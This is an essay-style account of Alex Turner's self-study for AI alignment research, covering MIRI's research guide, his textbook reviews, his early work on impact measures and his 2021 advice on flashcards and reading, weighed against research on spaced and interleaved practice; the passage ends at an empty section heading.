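# Alex Turner's self-study for AI alignment research: the textbook reviews and the advice that followed

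## The MIRI research guide and Turner's move into alignment in 2018

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the research field that works on it. In the 2010s many newcomers discovered the field through LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on mathematical foundations for safe AI. MIRI's research guide listed textbooks and papers for people who wanted to understand or join its technical research. In early 2018 Alex Turner, a computer science PhD student who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, began working through the books and reviewing them on the forum, mostly under titles containing "Insights from". He published advice based on the experience in January 2021, and in 2022 he criticised part of his original motive for studying.

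### The guide and its author

The research guide grew out of an older course list by Louie Helm, which also led Nate Soares to MIRI. In 2013 Soares worked through several of the textbooks on the list and posted reviews of them on LessWrong. A little over a year later, by then a MIRI researcher, he replaced the list with *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. Turner also posted reviews of the textbooks he studied, starting with Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory*, which Soares had reviewed before him.

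About ten weeks into this kind of study, Soares reported in *On learning difficult things* (2013) that he mostly got stuck on trivial things, such as a misreading, and lost hours to mistakes that someone looking over his shoulder could have corrected in seconds. His first piece of advice was to study with a friend, though he had not yet found one. He needed about three passes through each chapter of a textbook on model theory, the branch of logic that relates formal sentences to the structures they describe. On the first pass he could check each step of a proof without seeing where it was going, on the second he saw what the theorems meant, and only on the third did he see why anyone would want to prove them. He spent between 30 and 50 per cent of the time he set aside for that book actually studying, compared with a usual rate that he guessed was 80 per cent. When he could not do the problems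 at the end of a chapter, he explained the material in his own words in a text file, and the problems often became easy.

Soares also had doubts about the choice of books. In his *Book Review* (2013) of *Naïve Set Theory*, he wrote that he could not tell how much raw set theory is useful in modern AI research, and guessed that logic, model theory and provability theory mattered more. The new guide still listed set theory first. Soares's reason was that mathematicians formalise most of their subject in it, including the material in the other books on the list.

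Helm's broad list had included functional programming, numerical analysis and quantum computing. Soares cut it down to what readers needed to follow MIRI's active research, which at first meant no general textbook on AI. One LessWrong reader, who was trying to build an AI system at home, objected that a theory of safe AI is useless if it depends on assumptions that working programs have to break. Soares answered with Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess. Shannon specified an algorithm that would play perfect chess given unlimited computing power, without needing to know the tricks of the game-playing programs of his day. Soares thought MIRI was at the same early stage with safety. Another reader replied that Shannon did at least know the rules of chess, and that research on practical systems might one day show MIRI's whole formal framework to be the wrong one. That seems the better argument,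 and the guide later changed somewhat in that direction. In 2016 MIRI added a second research agenda, on machine learning, and by the time Turner came to the guide it had headings for statistics, machine learning and AI.

### Why MIRI wanted logic and decision theory

The 2018 guide began with the basics: set theory from Halmos, computability and logic from George Boolos and colleagues' *Computability and Logic*, probability from E. T. Jaynes, statistics from Larry Wasserman's *All of Statistics*, and AI in general from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It then listed MIRI's own research topics, with papers for each, followed by optional tools such as linear algebra and topology.

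Soares recommended so much logic because he thought nobody yet understood, even in theory, some of the reasoning that a reliable AI would have to do. In decision theory, for example, one problem is to find the best action for an agent inside a computer program that describes a whole universe. The obvious method is to work out what each possible action would lead to and pick the best. But the agent is itself a fixed program that will output exactly one action. Evaluating any other action means working out what would happen if a program did something that it does not do, and Soares called that question ill-defined. To study situations with several agents, MIRI's researchers built toy models in which each agent acts on what it can prove about the others. These models are the reason for the chapters on provability logic, which deals with what a formal system can prove about provability itself.

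Probability theory also has a gap, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it already knows. Soares illustrates the problem with a box that has one chute going in, two coming out and a Rube Goldberg machine between them. A person may know exactly which machine is in the box and how it works, but not have time to deduce which chute a ball will come out of. MIRI called this state logical uncertainty, and no complete theory of it existed when Soares wrote. A third topic was an AI that designs a more capable successor. The designer cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent system will do, so any confidence in it has to come from abstract argument. Lacking a better formalism, MIRI's researchers used proofs in first-order logic to model such arguments.

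Soares did not ask anyone to finish this long course of study. He told readers to learn the basics, then choose one topic that interested them and study it in depth, skipping whatever they knew and dropping any book they disliked. He described the guide as "a tool for figuring out where you can contribute", and warned against grinding through it for its own sake. A newcomer could reach MIRI by attending one of its workshops, or by solving an open problem and posting the result. He thought a paper or two was enough to catch up on corrigibility, the study of AI systems that accept correction from their makers, because the field was so new. Under that heading he also listed posts by the researcher Stuart Armstrong on AI systems that have little effect on their surroundings, which was also the area of Turner's first idea.

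### Twenty minutes on side effects

At the start of 2018, Turner was a second-year PhD student whose lab worked on molecules. He had just finished the Sequences, the long series of essays on reasoning and AI that forms LessWrong's core reading. Turner recalled in *Swimming Upstream* (2018) that he was curious about alignment but believed he had to "labor and study for long years before becoming worthy". He held this belief even though he would not have defended it if asked.

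Then he came across a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The posting asked for a strong mathematical background, which he did not think he had, and a research proposal. He had come to terms with the alignment problem only weeks before and had not read any results in the field. He doubted he could compete, but thought applying would at least teach him where to put his effort.

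To find a topic, Turner opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey of open research questions by Dario Amodei and colleagues. He was daunted by its 29 pages and decided to spend five minutes on the problem that interested him most, side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't account for vases, and no designer can list every such thing in advance. Turner began by working out what a successful answer would have to do, which led him to the idea in about twenty minutes.

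He called the method whitelist learning. It allows a few kinds of change and penalises all others. The agent divides what it sees into objects and keeps a set of probabilities for what each object is. People show it examples of acceptable changes. When its own actions change its beliefs about an object in any other way, it is penalised in proportion to the probability that has shifted. If none of the examples shows a vase turning into shards, the agent avoids breaking vases, even though nobody has mentioned them. Formulas that penalise an AI for how much it changes its surroundings are called impact measures, and they became Turner's first research subject.

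He was suspicious of the idea. He knew little of the field, so he supposed that the idea was already taken or obviously flawed, and he tried to break it. Because he did not trust himself to judge his own invention, he also wrote code and ran experiments, and the results favoured it. The results he published that June compare two agents in 100 small, randomly generated grid worlds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from reward, broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent completed every level and broke nothing when its sensors had reasonable levels of noise, but failed up to ten levels with more noise. However, the experiment supplied the objects and their categories, and finding good categories is much of the difficulty in the real world. Turner stated this assumption and described several failures he could not yet fix. A whitelisting agent would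 not detect any harm if someone passed a strong magnet over a hard drive, because the drive would still be a drive. It would also be "clingy", his word for an agent that tries to stop other people's side effects as well as its own.

CHAI accepted Turner when he had still not read most of the guide, which matters to anyone who takes his reading as a model. In *Becoming Stronger*, the series that collects his posts on working through the guide, five book reviews come before *Swimming Upstream*, which he posted on 3 June 2018. The books are Halmos, Russell and Norvig, Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, Wasserman, and the first volume of Terence Tao's *Analysis*, a subject for which the guide had no heading. None of them is devoted to logic or decision theory, the centre of MIRI's programme. He reviewed a reinforcement learning textbook later, though he had already built reinforcement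 learning agents for his experiments. Turner gave no exact date for the CHAI application, but he wrote the proposal in the same few months as he read the first of these books, possibly before he had opened any of them.

Turner could already program, and he was taking a university class in deep learning during those months. But he began without the years of preparation he had thought necessary, and without a love of mathematics. He explains in a footnote to *Swimming Upstream* that only a strong wish to do something about the problem got him to begin studying, and that he found out afterwards that he enjoyed it.

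### Leaving the lab

The internship would last a summer, and Turner's doctorate had about four years left. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that runs workshops on reasoning techniques, made him face this. During a shared car ride, he told her about his preparations for technical work on AI safety, and she asked why, in that case, he was working on molecules. He had no good answer, and a week passed before he sat down to think about it.

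Turner's advisor did not share his view that researchers should prepare safety measures for more advanced AI, and Turner suspected that the advisor would not support a change of subject. If he gave up his paid research position, he had no guarantee of money after the summer. If no other professor wanted this kind of work, he might have to end his studies or take on debt, which he estimated in the tens of thousands of dollars. CHAI accepted him while he was weighing these risks. This settled only his summer plans, and the good news made him uneasy because he thought it would be easy to be reckless at such a moment.

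So he sought advice from friends on CFAR's staff, his university's confidential advice services, and a mailing list of CFAR alumni, where AI safety researchers at universities and at organisations including MIRI answered him. He also imagined that a year had passed and the switch had proved a terrible mistake, asked himself why, and dealt with the few reasons that came up. Turner did not record those reasons, though they would probably be the most useful part of the story for a student in the same position.

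Turner granted that most graduate students who disagree with an advisor in this way are wrong and come to regret it. In response, he gave a detailed argument for the importance of AI safety, which he had tried to test by seeking out intelligent people who rejected it. He also drew some comfort from a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which respondents on average gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and from the 1,273 AI researchers who had signed a set of principles on AI drawn up by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. Turner took the survey figures from a 2015 article, *AI Researchers on AI Risk*, whose author cautioned that people who already took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to respond. Even at face value, these figures could show only that his worry was not a fringe one, not whether a second-year student could find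 a new advisor and a salary.

Turner found a new advisor, whom he did not name. His old advisor argued against the decision and against alignment research in general but, as Turner told a reader, respected his right to choose. He was to spend the summer at CHAI under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, working on whitelisting and on inverse reward design, a method in which an AI treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they want rather than taking it literally. *Swimming Upstream* ends before the internship had produced any results. It is a careful record of how he made a risky choice, written while he was pleased with that choice, and he offered it as "one data point".

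About a year later, Turner drew on the experience to advise a man in Australia who hoped to start a PhD and was doing a research project in computer vision. Turner recommended that he work on an alignment problem in his free time and study whatever it required. He should then make some proposals, to show that he could come up with new ideas and do research, and after that look for funding to work on alignment full time. Alternatively, he could build the skills during a PhD, in which case he should choose his committee carefully. Turner had picked professors who were easy to get along with and seemed likely to be open to long-term concerns about AI. He offered the man a call and an invitation to an online group for people interested in MIRI's research. He also pointed him to two essays by the researcher Andrew Critch on making good use of graduate school, but not to the textbooks. The man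 replied that his first difficulty was money, because doctoral pay in Australia was a quarter of his current salary and he had children to feed.

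## The textbook reviews, 2018 to 2020

Turner published thirteen "Insights" reviews between early 2018 and mid-2020, seven of them in 2018. Only six of the thirteen books are on the research guide. The table follows the order of the reviews in TurnTrout's series.

| Year | Book | Subject | On the research guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Naïve Set Theory* | Set theory | Yes, basics |
| 2018 | *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | AI | Yes, basics |
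| 2018 | *Linear Algebra Done Right* | Linear algebra | Yes, optional |
| 2018 | *All of Statistics* | Statistics | Yes, basics |
| 2018 | *Analysis I* | Real analysis | No |
| 2018 | *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* | Reinforcement learning | No |
| 2018 | *Analysis II* | Real analysis | No |
| 2019 | *Computability and Logic* | Computability, logic | Yes, basics |
| 2019 | *Judgment in Managerial Decision Making* | Decision-making | No |
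| 2020 | *Topology* | Topology | Yes, optional |
| 2020 | *A First Course in Ordinary Differential Equations* | Differential equations | No |
| 2020 | *A Friendly Approach to Functional Analysis* | Functional analysis | No |
| 2020 | Euclid's *Elements* | Geometry | No |

An older list of the books in Soares's guide has 19 titles. It has nothing by Tao or on reinforcement learning, and it lacks *All of Statistics*, a later addition.

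Turner's remarks explain part of the drift. While working through *Linear Algebra Done Right*, he noticed he had forgotten how to integrate by parts. He planned to go quickly through a calculus textbook, but he thought MIRI's mathematics was mostly discrete and suspected that real analysis was a luxury, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Two reviews later, he had finished the first volume of Tao. After the second volume, he said E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, one of the guide's basic texts, would be next, but no review of it followed. He also reviewed none of the guide's books on decision theory, game theory or provability logic. *Computability and Logic* is the only book in the table from the logical side of MIRI's programme, and Soares had asked readers to read only its first four chapters.

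### What a review contains

In a typical review, Turner gives each chapter a line or two rather than trying to summarise the book, and pauses to explain how he resolved points that had confused him. He usually includes a proof of his own and a verdict on the book. The review closes with a section called "Forwards", on what he had learned about studying and what he would read next. In the first of these sections, he reported that he read in the morning, near the fire with a good breakfast, and made sure that he looked forward to it more than to anything else in the day. He advised readers not to force themselves to study out of duty.

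*Turning Up the Heat*, his review of *Analysis II*, has one of the more substantial proofs. The exercise asks for a polynomial on the interval from −1 to 1 that never falls below zero, has an area of 1 under it, and is nearly zero except close to the middle. Turner raised 1 − x² to a high power N, which flattens everything except the peak, then multiplied by a constant to make the area 1. He knew from an earlier result that the area before scaling is at least 1/√N, so the constant is at most √N. The height is therefore at most √N(1 − δ²)ᴺ at a distance of δ or more from the middle. This bound shrinks towards zero as N grows, because the power falls much faster than the square root rises.

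These spikes are a step towards the Weierstrass approximation theorem, by which polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a finite interval as closely as one likes. Turner found the theorem "intensely beautiful" and remembered the moment when the outline of its proof came to him. He praised Tao's work, although he thought a few exercises and the pages on topology were botched. He warned that the second volume is far harder than the first, and advised readers to study linear algebra before its chapter on multivariable calculus.

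### Functions and Zorn's lemma

One of his earliest confusions came from programming. To a programmer, a function is a procedure that computes an output from an input. In set theory, it is a fixed set of ordered pairs, each containing an input and its output. The function that doubles whole numbers is the set containing (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and so on. Turner lost an hour trying to work out how such a set could look up a value efficiently, using only what Halmos had introduced so far. A commenter suggested thinking of a function as a "Platonic lookup table", in which each input has a fixed output and nothing is computed.

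The same confusion came back in the linear algebra book. Axler defines the sum of two functions by the rule (f + g)(x) = f(x) + g(x), and Turner kept feeling that the types did not match, as if a program were trying to add two things that cannot be added. He realised that he had been treating "set-theoretic functions" and ordinary mathematical functions as different things. Once he merged them, f + g was another set of pairs, and he explained it using the commenter's phrase. By the end of Halmos he could read the notation almost as easily as English, but he had not applied one of the book's most basic definitions when he next needed it.

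Zorn's lemma took longer. It concerns a collection in which some members rank above others, though many pairs may not be comparable. A chain is a part of the collection in which every two members are comparable. An upper bound of a chain is a member of the collection that ranks at least as high as everything in the chain. A maximal member has nothing above it, though it need not rank above everything else. The lemma states that if every chain has an upper bound, the collection has a maximal member. The proof has to deal with infinite collections, where starting at any member and repeatedly moving to a higher one may not reach a maximal member even after infinitely many steps.

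Turner understood the statement and the ideas in the proof, and read other versions of it, but he stared at it for three hours without following it. He went to his classes, and on the bus home he decided that he was going to understand it, and did. He could not say why he succeeded then, but guessed that his mind had made some progress during the day and that badly wanting the answer had helped. He then wrote a detailed version in his own notation, and decided that Halmos's proof was bad because it made the reader keep track of too many variables.

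### The method in numbers

Turner finished Halmos's book in just over a week while taking a heavy load of university courses. Before reading each proof, he tried to sketch one in his head. Sometimes his version looked short and easy because it skipped something a rigorous proof had to establish. He had no degree in mathematics, and he valued the exercise as a check on his judgement.

Turner's linear algebra review came four weeks after the one before it, and he spent one of those weeks at CFAR. The book has 561 exercises. He reported doing nearly all of those in the first seven chapters, but only a random 15 per cent of those in chapters 8 to 10, because he was getting less and less out of each one. He also skipped some exercises that depended on calculus he had forgotten, and wrote nothing down when he could see a solid proof in his head. He told a reader that a set of about 20 exercises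 took him at most three hours, and that the whole book took somewhat less than the 84 hours this implies. He had an outline for most exercises within a minute, while some took half an hour or more. But he had already studied the material in the first three chapters in a college course, which had also taught him to write proofs, so a complete beginner would probably need longer.

When he was stuck, he worked alone for 10 to 20 minutes before looking for a hint. Then he asked himself where he should have been looking, which he thought was more efficient than reading a solution. He needed fewer hints as he went on, even though the problems got harder. He checked his answers online. He cited the psychologists Rohrer and Pashler in support of this approach. They found that a study session should last until the student has mastered the material, but that continuing with it immediately afterwards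 is inefficient. Their result seems to support the 15 per cent sample better than it supports doing every exercise.

Turner did complete every exercise in *Analysis II*. In the second half, he thought about each problem for a few minutes before looking at the printed hints. Often he read a hint only after solving the problem. A warning in the hint about some special case would then give him a sinking feeling until he saw that he had already dealt with it.

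Turner thought his main remaining weakness in proofs was impatience. He was extremely cautious when a result was new, but wanted to take shortcuts when he already knew it to be true. He blamed this on programming, where a rough idea of what someone else's code does is often good enough. He warned that the reviews gave a somewhat distorted picture of him, because he wrote about his weak points to fix them.

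### An area that Riemann's method cannot measure

*Turning Up the Heat* also has a good example of what Turner hoped to gain from pure mathematics. The problem is to find the area under the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals 1 at every rational number (any number that can be written as a fraction) and 0 at every other number.

The Riemann integral, the one taught in school calculus, cuts the interval into short pieces. Multiplying the width of each piece by the function's highest value there and adding the results gives an upper sum. Using the lowest values instead gives a lower sum. For an ordinary curve, the two sums approach the same number, the area, as the pieces get shorter. For this function they don't, because every piece, however short, contains both rational and irrational numbers, so the highest value on it is 1 and the lowest is 0. Since the widths of the pieces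 add up to 1, every upper sum is 1 and every lower sum is 0. The upper and lower Riemann integrals therefore differ, so the function has no Riemann integral.

The Lebesgue integral starts from the values of the function. For each value, one finds the size of the set of points where the function takes it, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. This function has only two values, so its integral is

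1 × (size of the rationals) + 0 × (size of the irrationals).

The rationals have size, or measure, zero. Turner uses this fact without proving it. The standard proof starts by putting the rationals between 0 and 1 in a list. For any small length ε, one can cover the first number with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on. The intervals' total length is at most ε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the rationals have measure 0, which leaves measure 1 for the irrationals. The integral is therefore 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

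Turner concluded that Riemann was not far wrong, but that Lebesgue's definition comes closer to what integration means. He drew the general lesson that if you "rotate the problem slightly in your mind", you may find a cleaner way to think about it.

### Studying ahead of need

By the end of that summer, Turner had been working at CHAI for months and had made progress on impact measures by learning what he needed as he went. In *Turning Up the Heat* he asked whether learning this way was the better use of his time. He answered that "concept-shaped holes are impossible to notice". If he had never studied information theory, he would not notice when it offered a helpful way to see a problem. He added that mathematical training makes thinking more rigorous in general.

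Soares had made a related case for the optional subjects in the guide, because he thought that understanding one field of mathematics very well is often useful elsewhere. People often asked MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant what mathematics to study for the institute's theoretical work, and in March 2019 MIRI added a note to the guide with his view, which differed from Soares's. Garrabrant had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. By that rule, studying many subfields is a good idea, but Turner's time was better spent on *Analysis I* than on *Analysis II* or functional analysis.

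I expect nobody disputes that people have gaps in their knowledge they don't know about. But Turner's argument justifies reading almost any textbook and doesn't help in choosing one, because a person who doesn't know which concept is missing can't tell which book contains it. Someone who already knows the field may be able to identify the right book.

He also worried that nobody would tell him if his standards were too low. After reading Halmos, he imagined going to a workshop run by one of the MIRIx groups, which study MIRI's research, thinking he had learned the guide's material properly, and finding out that he had been too easy on himself. He asked readers for ways to prevent this. By the time he finished *Analysis II*, he was judging himself by whether he could solve serious problems that might otherwise stay unsolved until it was too late, and he did not think he could yet.

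### Help from readers

Publishing the reviews partly remedied both problems. The first drew 40 comments, and none of the later ones up to 2020 drew more than 17. A reader called Dacyn helped Turner clarify his account of what Halmos calls families, and others corrected him on polynomials. Axler mentions that no formula exists for the zeros of polynomials of degree five or higher, and Turner, astonished, had called this an incomputability result. Commenters pointed out that the theorem rules out only formulas built from the four arithmetic operations and roots. A computer can approximate the zeros as closely as anyone needs, and as efficiently as it can approximate the square root of 2. Turner added a note to the review. Later, after studying the theory behind the theorem, he came back to laugh at his mistake.

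His most regular helper was TheMajor, a mathematics graduate student with more than five years' experience as a teaching assistant, who occasionally answered his questions on Discord. Soares had wanted such a helper in 2013 but had not found one. TheMajor also offered to help other readers working through undergraduate textbooks.

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Turner told readers to skip exercise 17.6.3 because it was wrong. The exercise asks for a strict contraction, a function that brings points closer together, whose slope reaches 1 somewhere. A reader offered f(x) = x/(1 + x) on the interval from 0 to 1, which shrinks every distance and has slope 1 at 0. Turner replied that in his copy a strict contraction has to shrink all distances by at least some fixed factor c below 1, which this function does not do. He then gave a proof by TheMajor that no function could work under that definition.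 The slope at a point is the limit of ratios between distances after and before applying the function, so if none of those ratios exceeds c, the slope cannot exceed c either. The reader answered that Tao's list of corrections had changed the definition to require only that every distance get smaller. Turner agreed that the exercise was then solvable. He would have been unlikely to discover alone that his warning did not apply to the corrected text.

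Turner ended several reviews by offering to work with anyone who wanted to learn MIRI-relevant math, and he invited people who wrote to him to join a MIRIx Discord server.

### The 2019 grant

The reviews also helped Turner get funding. In spring 2019 he was a third-year student who supported himself by teaching, and he applied for a grant to spend one or more terms on alignment research. He received $30,000. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, explained his reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019*, a report on 21 grants totaling $875,150.

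Habryka wanted many other people to follow Turner's approach. In the report, he praises Turner for reading and reviewing many useful mathematics textbooks and for asking publicly what he should study. He gives Turner equal credit for working on open problems long before covering the mathematics usually considered foundational to the field, and for publishing his ideas early enough to get feedback. Because Habryka praises the combination, his praise can't show how much the textbooks contributed. He also worked on LessWrong, where the reviews appeared, and may have been more inclined than other funders to value this kind of public writing.

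Habryka was much less impressed by the research. He thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the central problems of alignment, and other researchers he had spoken to agreed. He recommended the grant because people whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work, and asked readers to see the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process only. In the application, Turner wrote that his new impact measure, Attainable Utility Preservation, came from asking how to keep an agent from fitting itself too closely to its environment, instead of which effects on the world count as impact. This resembles the lesson he drew from Lebesgue, and he designed the measure the same summer he was reading Tao's book, but he did not credit the book with the idea.

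In the same round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $10,000 to Orpheus Lummis, who planned to study textbooks and current AI methods before starting a PhD. Habryka wrote that time for self-study can be exceptionally important for people entering alignment, but he was less confident in this grant than in any other he recommended that round.

### The slowdown

By then Turner was reading much less. He published seven reviews in 2018 and two in 2019. MIRI had also stopped sending newcomers to the guide first. The March 2019 note recommended MIRI's workshops, *Embedded Agency* (an introduction to its theoretical research), and a set of exercises on fixed-point theorems.

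Turner came back to mathematics in 2020 with four more reviews. One was of James Munkres's *Topology*. He had wanted to learn topology from a proper book since Tao's treatment of it disappointed him. The last review, in the middle of the year, was of Euclid. His next post in the series was the advice of January 2021.

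## The advice of 2021 and how well it holds up

Turner read much less after 2018. In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, the advice he published in January 2021, he said he thought he had lost interest because he was forgetting almost everything he read. He rejected his earlier, more obvious explanation that he had simply developed an aversion to reading after he hurt his wrists typing up his thoughts on impact measures and became somewhat depressed. His wrists took two years to heal, and he posted less often.

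Turner distinguished implicit from explicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge is skill, such as writing proofs or reading equations quickly, and he had kept it. Explicit knowledge is what a person can state, such as definitions and theorems, and he estimated that he had forgotten about 95 per cent of it. He once returned to a graph theory textbook four months after reading a third of it and barely remembered the new material. Real analysis was an exception, because he used it regularly in his research. He suspected that part of his mind had noticed the waste. He also thought that, around the time of the injury, further textbooks had stopped adding much to his skills.

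In early 2020 an interviewer asked Turner to compute an integral that needed only integration by parts, a high school technique that reverses the product rule for derivatives. He could not do it, and he failed the interview. Two years earlier, in his linear algebra review, he had admitted to forgetting the technique. He had brushed up on calculus in spring 2019 but then went months without using it.

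The interview is good evidence that Turner forgot things, but weaker evidence that forgetting made him stop reading. He reached the new explanation by introspection, which he says had already misled him on the same question. His wrists probably recovered around when he began using flashcards for mathematics, in November 2020, so either the recovery or the flashcards could explain his renewed enthusiasm. The 95 per cent figure is a guess, since he did not test himself.

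### Flashcards for mathematics

His main recommendation was to use Anki every day. Anki is a flashcard program based on spaced repetition. It aims to show each card again before the user forgets it, lengthening the wait after a correct answer and shortening it after a wrong one.

Turner already knew Anki well. In college he used it to learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days. In an upper-level French class, he put whatever he did not know how to say into Anki, did no other studying, and got an A. But he had also failed to memorise dozens of lines of pseudocode for a sorting algorithm with it, and after that he never tried it for mathematics. He felt extremely silly when he finally thought of doing so.

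He advised readers to add a card whenever they found an idea interesting, without worrying much about the wording. One of his own Anki cards is a cloze deletion, in which the user supplies the missing part of a sentence: "an open map is a function that [...]". Because definitions alone are not enough, he also added problems small enough to solve in his head, and for proofs he concentrated on the key ideas. If he got a card wrong more than four times in its first week, he rewrote it. He did not require exact wording in his answers. He told a reader that he passes a card on the gravitational force between an apple and a person if he went through the right reasoning.

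Turner's preference for short cards came from a mistake. He first illustrated the post with long cards on representation theory, a branch of algebra. About a year later he called them a bad choice because he had forgotten them, and by then nearly all his new cards were short cloze deletions. When he first published the advice, he had used Anki for mathematics for only 71 days, which was long enough to show that he enjoyed it but too short to show whether he would remember the material for years.

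### The daily workload

In those 71 days Turner built a deck of about 900 cards, which took him around 30 minutes a day. In 2018 he had spent only about 10 minutes a day on a deck of nearly 10,000 French cards, most of them presumably old and rarely due. He said Anki is appealing because a user can add a constant number of cards each day "while retaining a constant average daily workload".

This is not quite true. Suppose the user never forgets a card, the first interval is one day, and each later interval is 2.5 times as long as the one before. The k-th review of a card then falls (2.5ᵏ − 1)/1.5 days after the user adds it, so the first six reviews come after about 1, 3.5, 9.75, 25, 64 and 162 days. After a month of adding 10 cards a day, the user has four earlier batches due each day, or 40 reviews. The daily total rises to 60 reviews after a year and 90 after ten years.

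The load therefore grows with the logarithm of time. It rises by 10 reviews a day each time the total time since the start grows about 2.5-fold, which is slow enough that Turner's practical point still holds. The model also comes close to his own figures. He added about 13 cards a day, which implies some 63 reviews a day by day 71, and Anki's forecast showed 58 due the next day. If he added no more cards, Anki's forecast averaged only nine reviews a day over the following three months.

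Forgotten cards add to the real review load, and so does aiming for near-perfect recall. *Spaced repetition recap* simulates a year with one user's Japanese deck, adding up to 10 new cards a day. The scheduler required far fewer reviews with a recall target of 70 per cent than with the default of 90 per cent.

### Four lessons about books

Turner's second lesson was to read several textbooks at once. In a subject like mathematics, each idea depends on earlier ones, and he thought the brain needs time to absorb an idea before the text builds on it. Switching to another book provides that time. Qiaochu Yuan, a mathematician known for answering questions online, had given him this advice early on, but he ignored it. By January 2021 he was reading a textbook on quantum computation, a broad introduction to higher mathematics and a very easy physics book side by side.

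He also told readers not to finish whole books, but to take the most useful 20 to 40 per cent of the concepts and exercises, put the concepts into Anki and move on. He used to finish books partly because he feared missing something crucial, and partly because ten completed textbooks look better on a résumé than partly read ones.

The fourth lesson was to choose easier books. Someone who studies quantum mechanics without knowing linear algebra has to learn the algebra, the postulates of the theory and how both connect to the physical world, all at the same time. Turner thought this takes longer than learning them in sequence. For fluid mechanics, he suggested starting with a book that has no calculus. The reader could learn Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on a submerged body equals the weight of the fluid it displaces, and use it to explain why logs float more easily than rocks.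 Partial differential equations could come next and the equations of fluid flow last, so that the student is confused about only one thing at a time.

Turner's last lesson, to accept approximate models, came from a failure in 2019. He got stuck on the second chapter of a high school chemistry textbook. The chapter presented the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus, but acknowledged that the model was wrong. Turner tried to work out why electrons can have only certain energies, which requires quantum mechanics. He couldn't, the chemistry began to feel "fake", and he gradually stopped opening the book. In 2021 he recommended noting such a confusion and correcting it later, when the flashcard comes up again.

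Turner admitted he had known the advice about easier books all along but had not followed it. He therefore told readers to decide immediately when and how they would act on his own advice.

### What research says about spacing

Turner could have found the main remedy, spreading study over separate sessions, in 2018. That year he quoted the abstract of Rohrer and Pashler's *Increasing retention without increasing study time* (2007) on when to end a study session. The sentence after the quoted passage is about the benefit of spreading study out.

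In one of the experiments they describe, students learned a procedure for counting permutations and then did either three or nine practice problems. The six extra problems had no detectable effect on test scores one or four weeks later. In another, one group did four problems in a single session and another did two in each of two sessions a week apart. On a test a week later, the spaced group scored 74 per cent and the other group 49 per cent. Students who did only two problems, in one session, scored 46 per cent. The best gap between sessions also grew with the delay before the test, from about a day when the test was 10 days later to about a month when it was six months later, which gives some support to Anki's growing intervals.

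Later research found a smaller benefit in mathematics. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) combined 27 studies of spaced against massed practice. On average, the spaced groups scored 0.28 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.38). The effect was 0.43 when students learned one procedure in isolation and 0.24 when the spacing was part of a course. For second-language learning, the review cites an effect of 0.80. Turner's own successes with Anki had been in Japanese and French, so they may have led him to expect too much from it in mathematics.

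Flashcards also make the user recall an answer instead of rereading it. The evidence that this helps in mathematics is thinner. Across seven studies, testing beat restudying with an effect size of 0.18, but the confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.44. Murray and colleagues also planned to measure the effect of combining spacing with recall, as Anki does, but found too few studies. In the spacing studies, the final test came at most six weeks after the last practice session, while Turner wanted to remember theorems for years.

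Spacing may not help everyone equally. *Initial Practice Performance Moderates the Distributed Practice Effect in Complex Procedural Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment with 61 primary school pupils in which spacing improved later problem-solving only for those whose first attempts were of middling quality. That would fit Turner's rule of making cards only from concepts he already understood, though the sample is small. In a doctoral thesis, Murray (2026) found no evidence that the complexity of a procedure changes the effect of spacing. That is mildly encouraging for someone studying measure theory, which is very different from the arithmetic, algebra, calculus and statistics in most of this research.

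### Mixing problems and mixing books

Research on interleaved practice may seem to support reading several books at once. In interleaved practice, consecutive problems need different methods, so students have to work out which method applies. *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, a summary from the US education department's research institute (IES), describes a trial led by Rohrer with 787 seventh-grade students in 54 Florida classes. Both groups got the same problems over about four months, mostly mixed for one group and mostly grouped by type for the other. On an unannounced test a month after a review assignment, the mixed group scored 61 per cent and the other group 38 per cent, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations.

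The trial was well designed, and both groups did the same mixed review sheet before the test. What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's service for judging education research, gave it the highest rating in a 2020 review, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*. But larger or longer trials have since found much less benefit. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results from 813 students in eight school districts, with an effect of 0.18 that just missed statistical significance. *A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 2023) found a gain of 0.28 standard deviations on short-term tests in Nigerian primary schools, but none on the cumulative tests at the end of the year.

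Turner's advice to rotate between textbooks differs from interleaving. A reader who puts down a quantum computing textbook and picks up an easy physics book knows which subject comes next and doesn't have to choose between methods. The spacing research is closer to his advice, because rotating between books puts days between sessions on each one. But those experiments spread out practice on material that students had already met, while Turner was talking about how fast to move on to new material. Interleaving is more relevant to his first lesson, since a deck of mixed practice problems makes the user identify the right method each time.

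For the advice to choose easier books and accept approximate models, Turner offered only his own experience and some plausible examples.

### Where he contradicted himself

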